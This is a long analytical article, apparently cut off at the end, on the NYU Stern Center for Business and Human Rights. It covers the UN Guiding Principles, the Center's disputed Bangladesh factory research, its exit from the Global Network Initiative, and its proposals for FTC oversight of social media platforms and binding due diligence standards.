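# The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and the UN Guiding Principles for Technology Companies

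## The UN Guiding Principles and the Center's first model, 2011–2016

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is a research and advocacy center at New York University's Stern School of Business. Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, who had worked together at the US State Department, founded it in March 2013 as the first human rights center at a business school. Its researchers study how the ordinary operations of companies affect workers, consumers and communities, and press companies and governments for changes. They started with clothing factories in Bangladesh and later turned to social media platforms and AI developers. Over the same years, the Center moved from urging companies to cooperate voluntarily towards arguing for regulation that a public authority can enforce with penalties.

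The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the field's common reference text. Its 31 principles, with commentary, cover what states and companies owe to people harmed by business activity. It is not a treaty, and no company breaks international law by ignoring it.

### Why the Guiding Principles are not binding

An earlier attempt would have been much closer to law. In 2003 a UN expert body approved a draft known as the Norms, whose 23 articles, written in treaty-like language, would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Most of the business community opposed the draft, while most human rights groups supported it. In 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that it had no legal standing. Governments then created the post of special representative to get past the stalemate, and in 2005 UN Secretary-General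 Kofi Annan appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to it.

In his 2006 interim report to the United Nations, Ruggie argued that the Norms could not both restate existing international law and bind companies, as their supporters claimed. Existing law placed duties on states, with possible exceptions for war crimes and crimes against humanity, so a text that bound companies would be new law. He also objected that the Norms contained no principle for dividing responsibilities between states and companies, only the phrase "spheres of influence", which has no settled legal meaning. He feared that duties would in practice shift to whoever had the capacity to meet them, and that a government unwilling to protect its own people could leave the job to an unelected corporation.

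Ruggie granted that there were legitimate reasons to want direct legal duties on companies where host governments cannot or will not act. He saw no conceptual barrier to states creating such duties, but they had not yet done so. He called his alternative "principled pragmatism". *Setting Higher Standards* (Richard-Carvajal, 2024), a report for the Center, describes the outcome as a compromise that companies would accept. The Human Rights Council, successor to the deadlocked Commission, endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011. The vote was unanimous, according to Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, an online guide to the text.

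### The three pillars

The Guiding Principles have three parts, or pillars: the state duty to protect, the corporate responsibility to respect, and access to remedy.

The state duty to protect restates existing obligations under human rights treaties. A government is not responsible for every abuse a company commits, but it breaches its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse. Ruggie recommended that states consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. In his view, international law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate what their companies do abroad. So if a New York clothing brand buys its shirts from Dhaka, Bangladesh may lack the means to fulfill its duty, and the United States is not clearly obliged to step in even though it has the means.

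The corporate responsibility to respect human rights applies to every business, whatever its size, sector or location. It rests on what society expects of companies, beyond what local law requires. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm it is involved in, even where the government enforces nothing.

Access to remedy means that people harmed by a company can file a complaint and get redress. States must provide courts and other public procedures for this, and companies should set up their own grievance channels. NomoGaia's *Access to Remedy* explains that industry initiatives that adopt human rights standards should also set up such channels.

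### Due diligence, step by step

A company shows that it respects human rights mainly through human rights due diligence, the process by which it identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harm to people's rights. In commercial due diligence a buyer looks for risks to itself. Here the risks that count are risks to other people. Ruggie (2011), in his *Statement to UN Human Rights Council*, listed four steps, which for a clothing brand would look roughly like this:

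1. Assess actual and potential impacts. The brand finds out which factories sew its shirts and asks about working hours, wages and fire exits, preferably asking the workers as well as the managers.
2. Integrate the findings and act on them. The people who place the orders, and not only the ethics department, have to know the findings and change what they do.
3. Track whether the response worked, for instance by going back to see if the exits are now open.
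4. Communicate how the company has addressed the impacts.

The four steps set no minimum standard, so a brand could complete them all while the factory stayed dangerous. The Center later based much of its case for binding law on this weakness.

The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, and what a company should do at the acting stage depends on which of these applies. If a factory makes its staff sew through the night behind a locked fire door, the factory's owner causes the harm. A brand that doubled its order a week before the deadline and refused to move the date contributes to the harm, because its purchasing pushed the factory towards the night shift. Another brand that ordered in good time, paid a workable price and banned forced overtime in its contract is still directly linked to the harm, because its shirts are sewn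 at the same tables. The responsibility extends to companies like this "even if they have not contributed to those impacts", according to the final text as quoted in Mondaq's *UN Special Representative Releases Final Version of the Guiding Principles*.

The owner must stop the practice and help repair the damage. The brand that contributed must change how it buys, use its leverage, meaning its power to change the factory's behavior, to reduce any remaining harm, and share in the remedy. The brand that is only linked must also use its leverage, but it doesn't have to pay compensation. The distinction between contributing and being linked therefore determines which brands owe money, and it is hard to draw when dozens of brands buy from one building.

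### The Center's method and what it assumes

Posner came to the Center after leading Human Rights First, an American campaigning organization, for almost three decades and then serving as the assistant secretary of state responsible for human rights under President Obama. In the Center's ten-year review, *A Decade of Leading the Way on Business and Human Rights*, he described its position from the first day as "pro-business, high standards". The Center assumed, rather than established, that sector-wide approaches to human rights make companies more predictable and profitable in the long term. This assumption matters because a company that expects to lose money by behaving well has little reason to do so voluntarily. The Center's income came largely from individuals, foundations and the business school; corporations supplied 5% in 2023.

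The Center describes its method, in *Our Methodology*, as four steps: diagnose problems, identify solutions, engage stakeholders and empower future leaders. The last of these is teaching, and it works slowly if it works at all, through graduates who reach positions of power and remember the course. The rest amounts to a theory of how research changes factories. Each link in the chain needs something to be true:

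1. Researchers find the business practice behind an abuse. This assumes that the cause lies in how an industry buys and sells, and that outsiders can get to see it.
2. They turn the finding into a rule for the whole industry, which assumes that competitors share enough of the problem for one rule to fit.
3. Companies, governments, unions and civil society groups meet and agree to the rule. Here the assumption is that firms will accept a cost if their rivals bear it too, and that the worst firms turn up. Ruggie had warned the United Nations in 2006 that voluntary initiatives tend to miss "determined laggards, who constitute the biggest problem".
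4. Somebody outside the company measures its performance and publishes the result. The data must be reliable and the assessor independent.
5. Investors and consumers reward the better performers. They have to read the results, and care.
6. Companies change their practices and workers become safer, provided that the companies have real power over the workplace and that someone pays for the repairs.

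Agreement among competitors and money for repairs look like the weakest points, and Bangladesh would test both.

### Why standards for each industry

The Center distinguishes between standards and metrics. A standard is a substantive rule against which an outside authority can judge a company's performance, and a metric is a measurable indicator of whether the company meets that standard. Dorothée Baumann-Pauly (2015), the Center's research director, explained in *Creating industry-specific standards to operationalize the "responsibility to respect"* why the Center wanted both at the industry level. She argued that nobody can tell whether a company has improved without knowing where it started, or compare results across years or companies unless the indicators stay the same. If each brand picks its own indicators, an investor cannot use their human rights reports to compare the brands. Common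 indicators would also create a level playing field and let companies pool money and expertise. This is why the Center wrote that it was not enough for each company to be on its own "journey".

The argument for comparable data is sound, but it does not settle who writes the rules. The Center's answer in these years was the multi-stakeholder initiative, in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments or unions set rules for an industry and check whether members follow them. Baumann-Pauly (2015) explained in *Addressing Corporate Human Rights Challenges through Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* that such bodies typically form after a scandal, in places where the state is unable or unwilling to act. Some only host discussion, and some certify a single product such as palm oil. The Center was interested in those that set standards for an industry and measure compliance.

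Its favorite example was the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in the supply chains of clothing and agricultural companies. Companies join voluntarily and then have to follow its code. Richard-Carvajal uses that code to show how a standard becomes something an outsider can check. Take child labor:

- The standard is that no one under 15 may work, or under the age for finishing compulsory school where that is higher.
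- One metric is whether the employer collects and keeps the documents needed to verify every worker's date of birth.
- An independent process then assesses the member company against the code's metrics.
- The association publishes a report on the gaps, and persistent or serious violations can lead to a further investigation.

This is much more demanding than a company's own account of its due diligence, but the metric measures paperwork. A factory with a complete file of forged birth certificates would meet it, so detecting the fraud depends on assessors comparing the files with the workers themselves. Other metrics in the code come closer to measuring conduct, such as the discrimination standard's ban on pregnancy tests for workers.

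Some of the Center's evidence that the model works came from people who had helped build it. Posner had helped found the association in the late 1990s, as a member of a White House task force on sweatshops. Baumann-Pauly had worked for it as a project officer and consultant, according to the Center's profile of her. In a working paper, she and her colleagues, including the association's former president, Auret van Heerden, assessed the association and the Global Network Initiative, a similar body for technology companies. They judged both on whether outsiders found the rules credible and whether the rules solved the problem. Baumann-Pauly called the first findings encouraging and said private collaboration could "in principle" fill the gap that governments left. However, two cases chosen by people close to one of them cannot show that such bodies work in general.

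### The Bangladesh research

On April 24, 2013, weeks after the Center opened, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The building housed five factories that made clothes for export. Foreign brands responded with two inspection programs. The Accord was a legally binding agreement between brands and trade unions, and the Alliance was a program of North American brands.

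Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly based their first report, *Business as Usual is Not an Option* (2014), on more than 100 interviews, two fact-finding trips and a closed meeting in New York of more than 60 people from brands, factories, unions and governments. They concluded that the main danger was "indirect sourcing", in which a large factory takes an order and passes part of it to smaller ones, often without the brand's knowledge. Banks encouraged this by basing loans on the volume of a factory's orders and exports instead of its capacity. Each handover reduced the profit margin, until the last workshop could not afford basic safety equipment. Interviews are better suited to learning how such a system operates than to measuring its size, and the estimate of 5,000 to 6,000 factories, compared with fewer than 2,000 in the two programs, was rough.

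The report also treated the Accord and the Alliance as fundamentally similar. UNI Global Union and industriALL (2014), two global union federations behind the Accord, replied that Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly had misstated two key points about the Accord and based faulty recommendations on them.

The second study tried to count. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, merged five lists of factories from the government, two trade associations, the Accord and the Alliance. Business students removed more than 3,800 duplicates by hand from some 11,000 records, which left 7,179 factories with 5.1 million workers. The Accord and the Alliance, on this count, reached 27% of the factories and 45% of the workers. After 3,425 inspections only eight factories had passed a final one. (The report gives this as 0.002%; it is about 0.2%.)

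In June 2015, survey teams also spent three days walking every street of two Dhaka sub-districts, Tongi and Rampura. They found 479 garment facilities, of which 153, or 32%, were informal subcontractors that produced at least partly for export and were not registered with anyone. This is the strongest part of the research because it documents factories that were not on any list. But the Center had picked areas dense with factories, so the 32% figure cannot be generalized to the whole country, and the surveyors did not ask about working conditions. The workshops were also small, with a reported average of 55 workers each, or about 8,400 in total.

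Labor scholars Anner and Bair (2016) examined the database in *The Bulk of the Iceberg* and found that it listed the five destroyed Rana Plaza factories as current exporters. More than 2,800 entries appeared only on the trade associations' lists, which nobody regularly purged of closed firms. Four entries in a hidden spreadsheet column had added 335,000 nonexistent workers. The Center's surveyors had located only 140 of the 377 listed factories in their two sub-districts. Of the 100 largest factories that the Center had marked as outside the Accord and the Alliance, 52 were on those programs' supplier lists.

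| | The Center's estimate | The critics' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Export factories | 7,179 | At least 2,000 fewer |
| Garment workers | 5.1 million | 3.85 million |
| Workers under the Accord and the Alliance | 2.3 million (45%) | 2.75 million (71%) |
| With government inspections added | Not estimated | 3.43 million (89%) |

The Center defended its work in its *Response to Penn State Center for Global Workers' Rights Bangladesh research critique* (2016), saying it had already described the list as including closed factories and missing unregistered ones. Six other academics found that answer inadequate in *NYU Stern Center defence of Bangladesh labour report fails to engage* (Fine, Bartley and colleagues, 2016). In its *Second response on its Bangladesh research* (2016), the Center explained its method in more detail and disclosed that it had chosen not to correct even obvious errors because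 it could not verify all the entries. It also argued that the programs' lists held 1,852 factories in late 2014, in line with its own count, but it did not explain the 52 large ones.

The critics have the better case on coverage. Their 71% estimate is uncertain because it uses a total of 3.85 million workers, the midpoint between the lowest and highest published guesses. But even with the Center's own total, after removing 335,000 nonexistent workers, the corrected figure of 2.75 million covered workers puts coverage at about 58%, which is too high to call the tip of an iceberg. The critics' case does not overturn the finding that unregistered subcontracting for export exists and that inspectors were not reaching it.

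The dispute mattered because it affected where money should be spent. On February 2, 2016, as Anner and Bair were finishing their critique, fire broke out at Matrix Sweaters, a direct exporter with 6,000 workers that appeared on both programs' lists. Anner and Bair saw the fire as confirmation that large, known factories were still dangerous and that the existing programs needed to finish their work. The Center took it as proof that inspection without funding fixes little, and both readings fit the facts. The Alliance put the average cost of repairs at $250,000 to $350,000 per factory, and brands largely left the bill to the owners. The Center proposed a taskforce to divide the cost among brands, suppliers, governments, lenders and charities, but it could not make any of them pay.

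In the ten-year review, Posner wrote that the Center's work "contributed to considerable improvement in factory safety in Bangladesh". A 2018 report by the Center found that factories had become safer, and its summary credits the efforts of Western brands and retailers. This record doesn't show how much the Center's research and meetings added to those efforts.

### Remedy channels at 369 companies

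*No Rights Without Remedies* (2017) later applied the idea of a common baseline to access to remedy. The Center looked for grievance mechanisms, the channels through which a worker or neighbor can bring a complaint, in public information about 369 companies that had publicly committed to respecting human rights. A quarter of the companies, roughly 92, had none.

As a test of whether companies keep their commitments, this is simple and fairly damning, because the sample contained only companies that had made the promise. For the same reason, it cannot describe business in general. Public information is also an imperfect guide, since one company may run a channel it does not advertise and another may advertise a hotline that no factory worker has heard of. Under the Guiding Principles, a mechanism should also be accessible, predictable and fair, among other things. To learn whether the other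 three-quarters gave anyone a remedy, a researcher would need to know how many complaints came in, who made them, and what the company did about them.

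## Social media, from voluntary commitments to federal oversight, 2014–2025

The Center first approached technology companies through the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the sector's counterpart to the Fair Labor Association. GNI started in 2008, after allegations that large technology companies were complicit in censorship and privacy violations in China and elsewhere. It brings together companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. The companies, including Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and Facebook, commit to principles on free expression and privacy and agree to have their performance assessed, as the Center explained in *Center joins the Global Network Initiative* (2014).

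GNI's framework is for companies that receive demands from governments, according to *Global Network Initiative* (2017), a profile by MSI Integrity, which evaluates initiatives like GNI. A government might tell a company to block a website or hand over a user's private information. This focus left out harm that comes from a platform's own design. The framework has little to offer if, for example, a ranking algorithm spreads a false rumor about a religious minority because angry users keep commenting on it.

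### Why the Center left GNI

Posner and Labowitz had helped form GNI while they worked at Human Rights First, as GNI noted in *The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights Joins GNI* (2014). The Center became a member in September 2014 and resigned sixteen months later.

Its letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016), was mainly about how GNI assessed companies. In spring 2015 GNI's board, hoping to attract telecom companies, had removed the word "compliance" from its governing documents, and assessors would now ask whether a company was making "a good-faith effort" to apply the principles. Posner and Labowitz replied that this was "not a meaningful standard", because they assumed every member was making an effort. They also found the assessments too expensive for companies and too opaque for the public. GNI's annual budget was under $1 million,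 and seven telecom companies were about to join as observers at a steep discount.

GNI knew about some of these problems, and in its *GNI Strategic Review* the board agreed to recommendations on fundraising, staff capacity and assessment. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the Center objected that GNI had set the newcomers' terms before deciding what it would require of anyone.

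Two civil society members also left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, withdrew in 2013 because, after the revelations about US surveillance, it no longer believed member companies could speak freely about their security systems. Human Rights in China, a founding member, resigned in July 2016 and stressed the need for meaningful compliance (HRIC, 2016). These departures are a problem for the Center's first model because Baumann-Pauly had used GNI as one of her two examples of promising private cooperation. By 2016, the Center itself thought GNI could not perform its basic functions.

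### Asking the platforms to regulate themselves

Paul Barrett, who had been a journalist and author on business and law for more than three decades, joined the Center in September 2017. The Center published six papers on social media between November 2017 and September 2020. In the early ones, it asked companies to act voluntarily. In his 2019 report on the coming US election, for example, Barrett urged platforms to remove demonstrably false posts instead of only labeling them, and to keep copies in an archive for researchers.

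The Center first looked to companies to take responsibility for content on their platforms because it held that governments should generally not regulate content. It argued that such regulation invites official censorship and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution also restricts it.

### Content moderation as a supply chain

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) studied content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay online, much as the Center had studied the clothing industry. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter outsourced most of this work, and Barrett compared the arrangement to garment production in Bangladesh. He asked whether outsourcing exploited workers and whether it made the platforms less safe.

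He focused on Facebook, the largest of the three and the most willing to answer questions. All three companies refused his requests to visit moderation sites, so he interviewed former moderators, along with executives and outside experts. Facebook would not tell him what share of its moderators worked for vendors.

Christopher Gray, one of the former moderators, worked in Dublin for a vendor called CPL Resources, starting at €12.98 an hour. He remembered eight days of cursory training and a target of 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items in a shift. Facebook denied that its vendors enforced quotas. Gray later watched videos of killings and torture, and a doctor diagnosed him with a form of post-traumatic stress disorder. He said the vendor offered yoga and finger painting, but according to his lawsuit, its health insurance excluded mental health care.

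Other evidence supported the claim about health risks. Accenture, another vendor, asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the job could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to a $52 million settlement that covered more than 10,000 current and former US moderators.

The report is less persuasive that outsourcing caused the harm. Barrett acknowledged that the images could harm direct employees too, and argued that vendors tend to provide worse care. But he had no comparison group of moderators employed directly by the platforms. He also had few witnesses, and Gray was suing while two others were considering it.

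Barrett also linked outsourcing to violence abroad, since platforms had entered countries without enough moderators who knew the local languages. Facebook's moderators understood about 50 languages, while the platform supported more than 100. In the Indian state of Assam, the campaign group Avaaz reported 213 clear examples of hate speech to Facebook, which removed 96 of them. These cases show neglect, but a company could hire Assamese speakers through a vendor as well as directly.

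The report's figures on scale were:

| | Figure in 2020 |
|---|---|
| People moderating Facebook and Instagram | 15,000 |
| People moderating YouTube and other Google products | About 10,000 |
| People moderating Twitter | About 1,500 |
| Items that users and software flagged on Facebook each day | More than 3 million |
| Moderators' error rate, by Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 estimate | More than 10% |

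Barrett calculated some 300,000 mistakes a day from the last two figures. He recommended that Facebook double its moderators to 30,000 and gradually make them employees. Three million items a day divided among 15,000 moderators is 200 each, far below the pace Gray described. Days off and repeat reviews may explain part of the gap. Barrett offered the doubling as a starting point and did not derive it from the workload.

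Barrett's other recommendations included proper medical care, a senior official in charge of moderation at each company, and more fact-checking. Seven of his eight recommendations were requests to the companies. The remaining one was to explore "narrowly tailored" government regulation, which he made his main subject three months later.

### Section 230 and the case for an agency

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it after two court rulings made it legally risky for a company to moderate its site. In 1991 a judge found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post because it hosted a forum passively, like a bookshop. In 1995 another court held Prodigy liable because it had moderated its bulletin board, like a publisher. Under Section 230, a person defamed by a post can sue its author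 but generally not the platform, whether or not the platform moderates. Exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property.

By 2020, presidential candidates Donald Trump and Joe Biden both wanted to revoke Section 230. In *Regulating Social Media*, Barrett (2020) argued for keeping it, because without it small sites could not survive the lawsuits and platforms would delete legitimate posts to avoid being sued. He proposed a "quid pro quo", an idea he took from Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman and her co-authors, under which a platform could either accept new duties or give up its immunity.

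Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, proposed one such duty. A platform would keep its immunity under Section 230 only if it took "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses that clearly cause serious harm. A judge would assess the platform's general practices before trial, so it would not lose immunity over one mistake. In a 2019 case, a man sued the dating site Grindr after a former boyfriend allegedly impersonated him there and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Grindr had ignored his complaints, but Section 230 barred the lawsuit. Under Citron's proposal, Grindr would have had to show that it had a reasonable way of handling such complaints before it could claim immunity.

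Barrett also proposed a Digital Regulatory Agency to enforce the new duties without deciding what users may post. His list of duties did not fit that limit well. Platforms would have to remove posts that their fact-checkers had found to be false, so a company would have to delete lawful speech to keep a government benefit. He also wanted the agency to ensure that algorithms did not favor "extreme and unreliable" material, which the agency would have to define.

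Barrett was also interested in Facebook's suggestion that government set a maximum for "prevalence", the company's measure of how often users actually see harmful content. In the Center's terms, prevalence is a metric and the maximum would be a standard. Facebook estimated that violent and graphic content accounted for no more than eight in every 10,000 views. Barrett called the approach promising but warned that companies could lower their numbers by changing definitions, so a regulator would have to check the calculations.

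Julie Brill, a Microsoft executive and former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Barrett that partisanship would paralyze a new agency. He called this a serious concern but answered that the possibility of failure should not rule out an experiment.

### The 2022 white paper

*Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies* (Barrett and Warnke, 2022) shifted the Center's proposal for federal oversight from a new agency to an existing one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Barrett told Hendrix (2022), in *The FTC and Social Media Regulation*, that the Center had first asked companies to regulate themselves more vigilantly, but that "this just wasn't happening with sufficient vigor".

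The white paper's best evidence came from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Facebook said publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 95% before any user reported it. That figure left out the hate speech Facebook never removed, and the company's own analysts estimated that it acted on perhaps 3–5% of the total. Outsiders could not easily check such claims. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had given researchers a dataset with significant errors and had shut down a study of political advertising by researchers at New York University.

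Barrett and Warnke based their proposal on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Under their proposal, Congress would extend both ideas to large platforms. Failing to maintain a procedurally adequate moderation system would count as unfair, and hiding how the platform ranks, recommends and removes posts would count as deceptive.

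Procedural adequacy has three requirements:

- clear rules on what the platform allows;
- enforcement practices that users can understand, with enough staff and technology to carry them out;
- a way for users to appeal.

The company would still write the rules and make every decision about individual posts. The proposal was modeled on an FTC case against the Wyndham hotel chain, which alleged that Wyndham's weak data security had exposed guests to millions of dollars in fraudulent card charges. Wyndham settled after a federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2015. The court reasoned that a company acts unfairly when it attracts customers with a privacy policy, spends too little to honor it and keeps the profits.

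Barrett thought the FTC could do some of this under existing law but was unlikely to try without a mandate. Barrett and Warnke therefore asked Congress to:

1. direct the FTC to oversee large platforms and write the new duties into law;
2. create a digital bureau inside the agency, with additional annual funding in the region of $500 million;
3. confirm that the FTC can seek money in federal court, a power that the Supreme Court had limited in 2021;
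4. require platforms to disclose data on their algorithms and to keep searchable libraries of their advertisements;
5. ban the FTC from setting content rules or influencing decisions about posts;
6. stop platforms from using Section 230 as a defense against the FTC, and remove its protection in private lawsuits over certain harmful content that their algorithms had amplified.

A bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff contained a similar bureau with about 500 staff. Congress did not pass it.

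### A platform that would fail

A hypothetical video platform with 60 million American users bans threats of violence and promises that a trained reviewer will look at every report within 24 hours and that users can appeal. But it employs nobody who reads Spanish, its software closes any unread report after two days, and its appeal form sends an automatic refusal. When a user reports a Spanish-language video that calls on people to burn down a mosque on her street, nobody looks at it.

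The platform meets the first requirement because its rule is clear. It fails the second because it has not hired the people it needs to keep its promise, and the third because nobody reads the appeals. The FTC could prove its case from staffing records and the log of unread reports, without deciding whether the video was a threat. Users could avoid the injury only by leaving the platform, and an appeal form that nobody reads benefits no one. The FTC could seek a court order requiring the company to staff the review queue and answer appeals, and possibly a penalty.

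However, the company can comply more easily by deleting the promise. A platform that openly allows almost anything and properly enforces its few rules would comply. Barrett and Warnke admitted that this was true of sites such as Gab and Parler, but argued that mainstream platforms were "extremely unlikely" to cut back moderation significantly because spam and hate speech would drive away users and advertisers.

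That prediction has not held up well. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut its moderation staff and loosened its rules. Many advertisers left, but this did not deter him. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. When companies weaken their commitments in this way, a law that holds them to their promises has less effect.

### The First Amendment limit

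In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how the largest platforms could moderate posts. The laws also required certain disclosures, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Moody v. NetChoice & NetChoice v. Paxton*. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws. According to the Center's summary, *NetChoice Amicus Brief* (2023), the Center argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that the restrictions on moderation violated the First Amendment, but urged the justices not to immunize the industry from all regulation.

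The Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* on July 1, 2024. It sent both cases back without upholding the laws or striking them down, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere simply to get a balance of views it prefers. This supports the white paper's proposed ban on content decisions by the FTC.

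The ruling leaves the rest of the proposal uncertain. Both states also required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post, which is close to what procedural adequacy would require. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether such requirements unduly burden expression. That test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about facts that advertisers must disclose. Goldman (2023) had argued in *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton* that *Zauderer* should not apply and that mandatory explanations make censorship easier. An official who disliked a platform's removals could investigate its explanations, and the platform might then stop removing such posts.

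Barrett and Warnke expected courts to uphold their plan if they treated it as consumer protection. If courts treated it as an indirect restriction on speech, they would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The white paper makes the second reading easier than it should be by defining the consumer's injury as exposure to hateful or false content, so the agency's power depends partly on what users post. Defining the injury as the company's broken promise would be easier to defend, because the injury would be the same whatever the company had promised to remove.

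### The FTC's 2025 inquiry

Barrett and Warnke had considered what might happen if a president who felt wronged by the platforms controlled the FTC. They answered that a president could also abuse the tax service or the military, and that possible abuse "can't be a determinative argument" against giving an agency the power to do its job.

In February 2025 the FTC, under Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice as chair, opened a public inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms. The agency invited users to describe how platforms had banned them or limited their reach because of their opinions, and it objected to confusing, unpredictable procedures and decisions that users could not appeal. The following month Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners.

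The inquiry only requested comments and imposed no penalties. But its complaints about procedure closely resembled those the white paper had proposed that the FTC pursue. It also served the political claim that platforms censor conservatives, which Barrett and his colleague J. Grant Sims had called unfounded in the Center's *False Accusation* (2021).

The ban on content decisions would not have prevented this, because an agency can choose which broken promises to investigate. One chair could pursue platforms that leave up threats they promised to remove, and the next could pursue platforms that remove posts without a proper appeal. Both would be enforcing procedure, but they would push platforms towards different mixes of speech. Brill's 2020 warning therefore applies to the FTC as much as to a new agency.

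The Center's defenders can point out that the inquiry went ahead without the white paper's reforms, so rejecting them did not prevent political use of the regulator's power. An explicit ban on content decisions by the regulator would also have given platforms another argument in court. But the reforms would have given the same chair a dedicated bureau, far more money and clearer authority to seek penalties. The comparison with the tax service doesn't answer this objection, because a regulator that supervises how companies handle speech can do a particular kind of damage just by opening an investigation.

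Posner continued to defend regulation after the inquiry began. At a forum on March 19, 2025, he debated whether regulation was lawful and workable with Daphne Keller, a platform regulation specialist at Stanford and a critic of such proposals. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, recorded the forum for its podcast.

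## The case for binding human rights standards, 2021–2026

While Barrett argued for regulating platforms, Baumann-Pauly was rethinking the Center's approach to supply chains. France had passed a due diligence law in 2017, Germany and Norway had followed, and in March 2021 the European Parliament approved the outline of an EU law. These laws required companies to carry out human rights due diligence but did not define how much was enough in each industry. In October 2021 Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher, in *Seeking a ‘Smart Mix’*, supported mandatory rules and proposed that regulators take these definitions from strong multi-stakeholder initiatives.

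They worried that if a law required "adequate" due diligence and nobody knew what that meant for a clothing brand, a court would probably defer to any company that had an internal process and seemed to act in good faith. American courts already treat directors' decisions this way under the "business judgment rule". The Center had left GNI over a similar good-faith test. Earlier in 2021, Baumann-Pauly and Trabelsi had argued in *Complementing Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* that without standards, a company can treat due diligence as a formality, claim to be on a journey and never have to prove any progress.

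Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, was their example of good practice that fell short. It published a map of its suppliers that gave each site's address and number of workers and showed whether it had a union. But the map left out subcontractors and gave no independent information on whether a factory complied with the company's code. Under their proposal, a regulator could assess whether the brand's due diligence was good enough to detect violations of a rule such as the Fair Labor Association's 48-hour limit on the working week.

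### Which initiatives are strong enough

The proposal works only if some initiatives deserve this role, and a study published fifteen months earlier suggested that few did. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covered 40 initiatives, which had more than 10,000 participating companies and included the Fair Labor Association and GNI. It found that the initiatives helped companies and campaigners learn from each other and build trust, but did not protect people from abuse, hold companies accountable or provide effective remedies.

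Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher replied that this was an overgeneralization and set five conditions an initiative must meet before it helps define the law. The table compares these conditions with MSI Integrity's findings and with figures on boards and penalties from *The New Regulators* (2018), an earlier report on such initiatives.

| Condition | What the surveys found |
|---|---|
| All stakeholder groups share in decisions | In 40% of initiatives, one group outnumbered every other by at least two to one |
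| Standards follow international law and technical expertise | One of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives required a living wage by a fixed date |
| Independent monitors check compliance | Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits |
| Penalties escalate as far as expulsion | One in five initiatives had no power to sanction members |
| The public can see the results | Half of the initiatives that monitored compliance published their reports online |

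These figures describe the field as a whole, so a few initiatives could still be good. But the only initiative that Baumann-Pauly and Glimcher said met all five conditions was the Fair Labor Association, and they had partly modeled the conditions on it.

Even that is doubtful. Bennett Freeman, an early member of the association's board, defended multi-stakeholder initiatives against MSI Integrity in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, but he wrote that the lack of trade unions in the association's governance had undermined its credibility. *Seeking a “Smart Mix”*, the Geneva Center for Business and Human Rights' official summary of the paper, includes labor among the groups that should have equal decision-making power, and by that standard the Center's model initiative fails the first condition.

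An initiative could meet all of the conditions without any evidence that its standards make workers better off. Of the 20 oldest initiatives in MSI Integrity's database, only five had directly measured their effect on rights holders in the previous five years.

Despite their disagreement, both sides wanted public regulation, and neither thought membership of an initiative should be enough to satisfy a due diligence law.

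### The argument of *Setting Higher Standards*

In October 2024 Richard-Carvajal proposed a larger role for governments. She wanted public authorities to develop and enforce the standards, though she still recommended multi-stakeholder initiatives as a model and a complement to law.

Her argument starts from the premise that voluntary efforts have not had enough effect. Thirteen years after the Guiding Principles, she saw insufficient evidence that most workers were better off, even at companies that had formally embraced the principles. Part of the problem was a continuing lack of clear data on how well companies performed on human rights, which a UN working group reported in 2021. She based her stronger claim, that conditions remain very poor in many countries, on the Center's own reports on Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Qatar and Ethiopia. Those reports can show that abuse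 continued, but not how much worse it would have been without the Guiding Principles. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has since reported a gap between standards and action in supply chains (Lawler, 2026, *Action on responsible business failing to reach supply chains*).

The second premise is that due diligence is a tool for assessing a company's conduct, not a standard for judging it. Richard-Carvajal supported this by comparing incentives. A company saves money by finding hidden debts in a firm it wants to buy, but if it looks for forced overtime at its suppliers, it finds problems that cost money to fix, so it has a reason not to look too hard.

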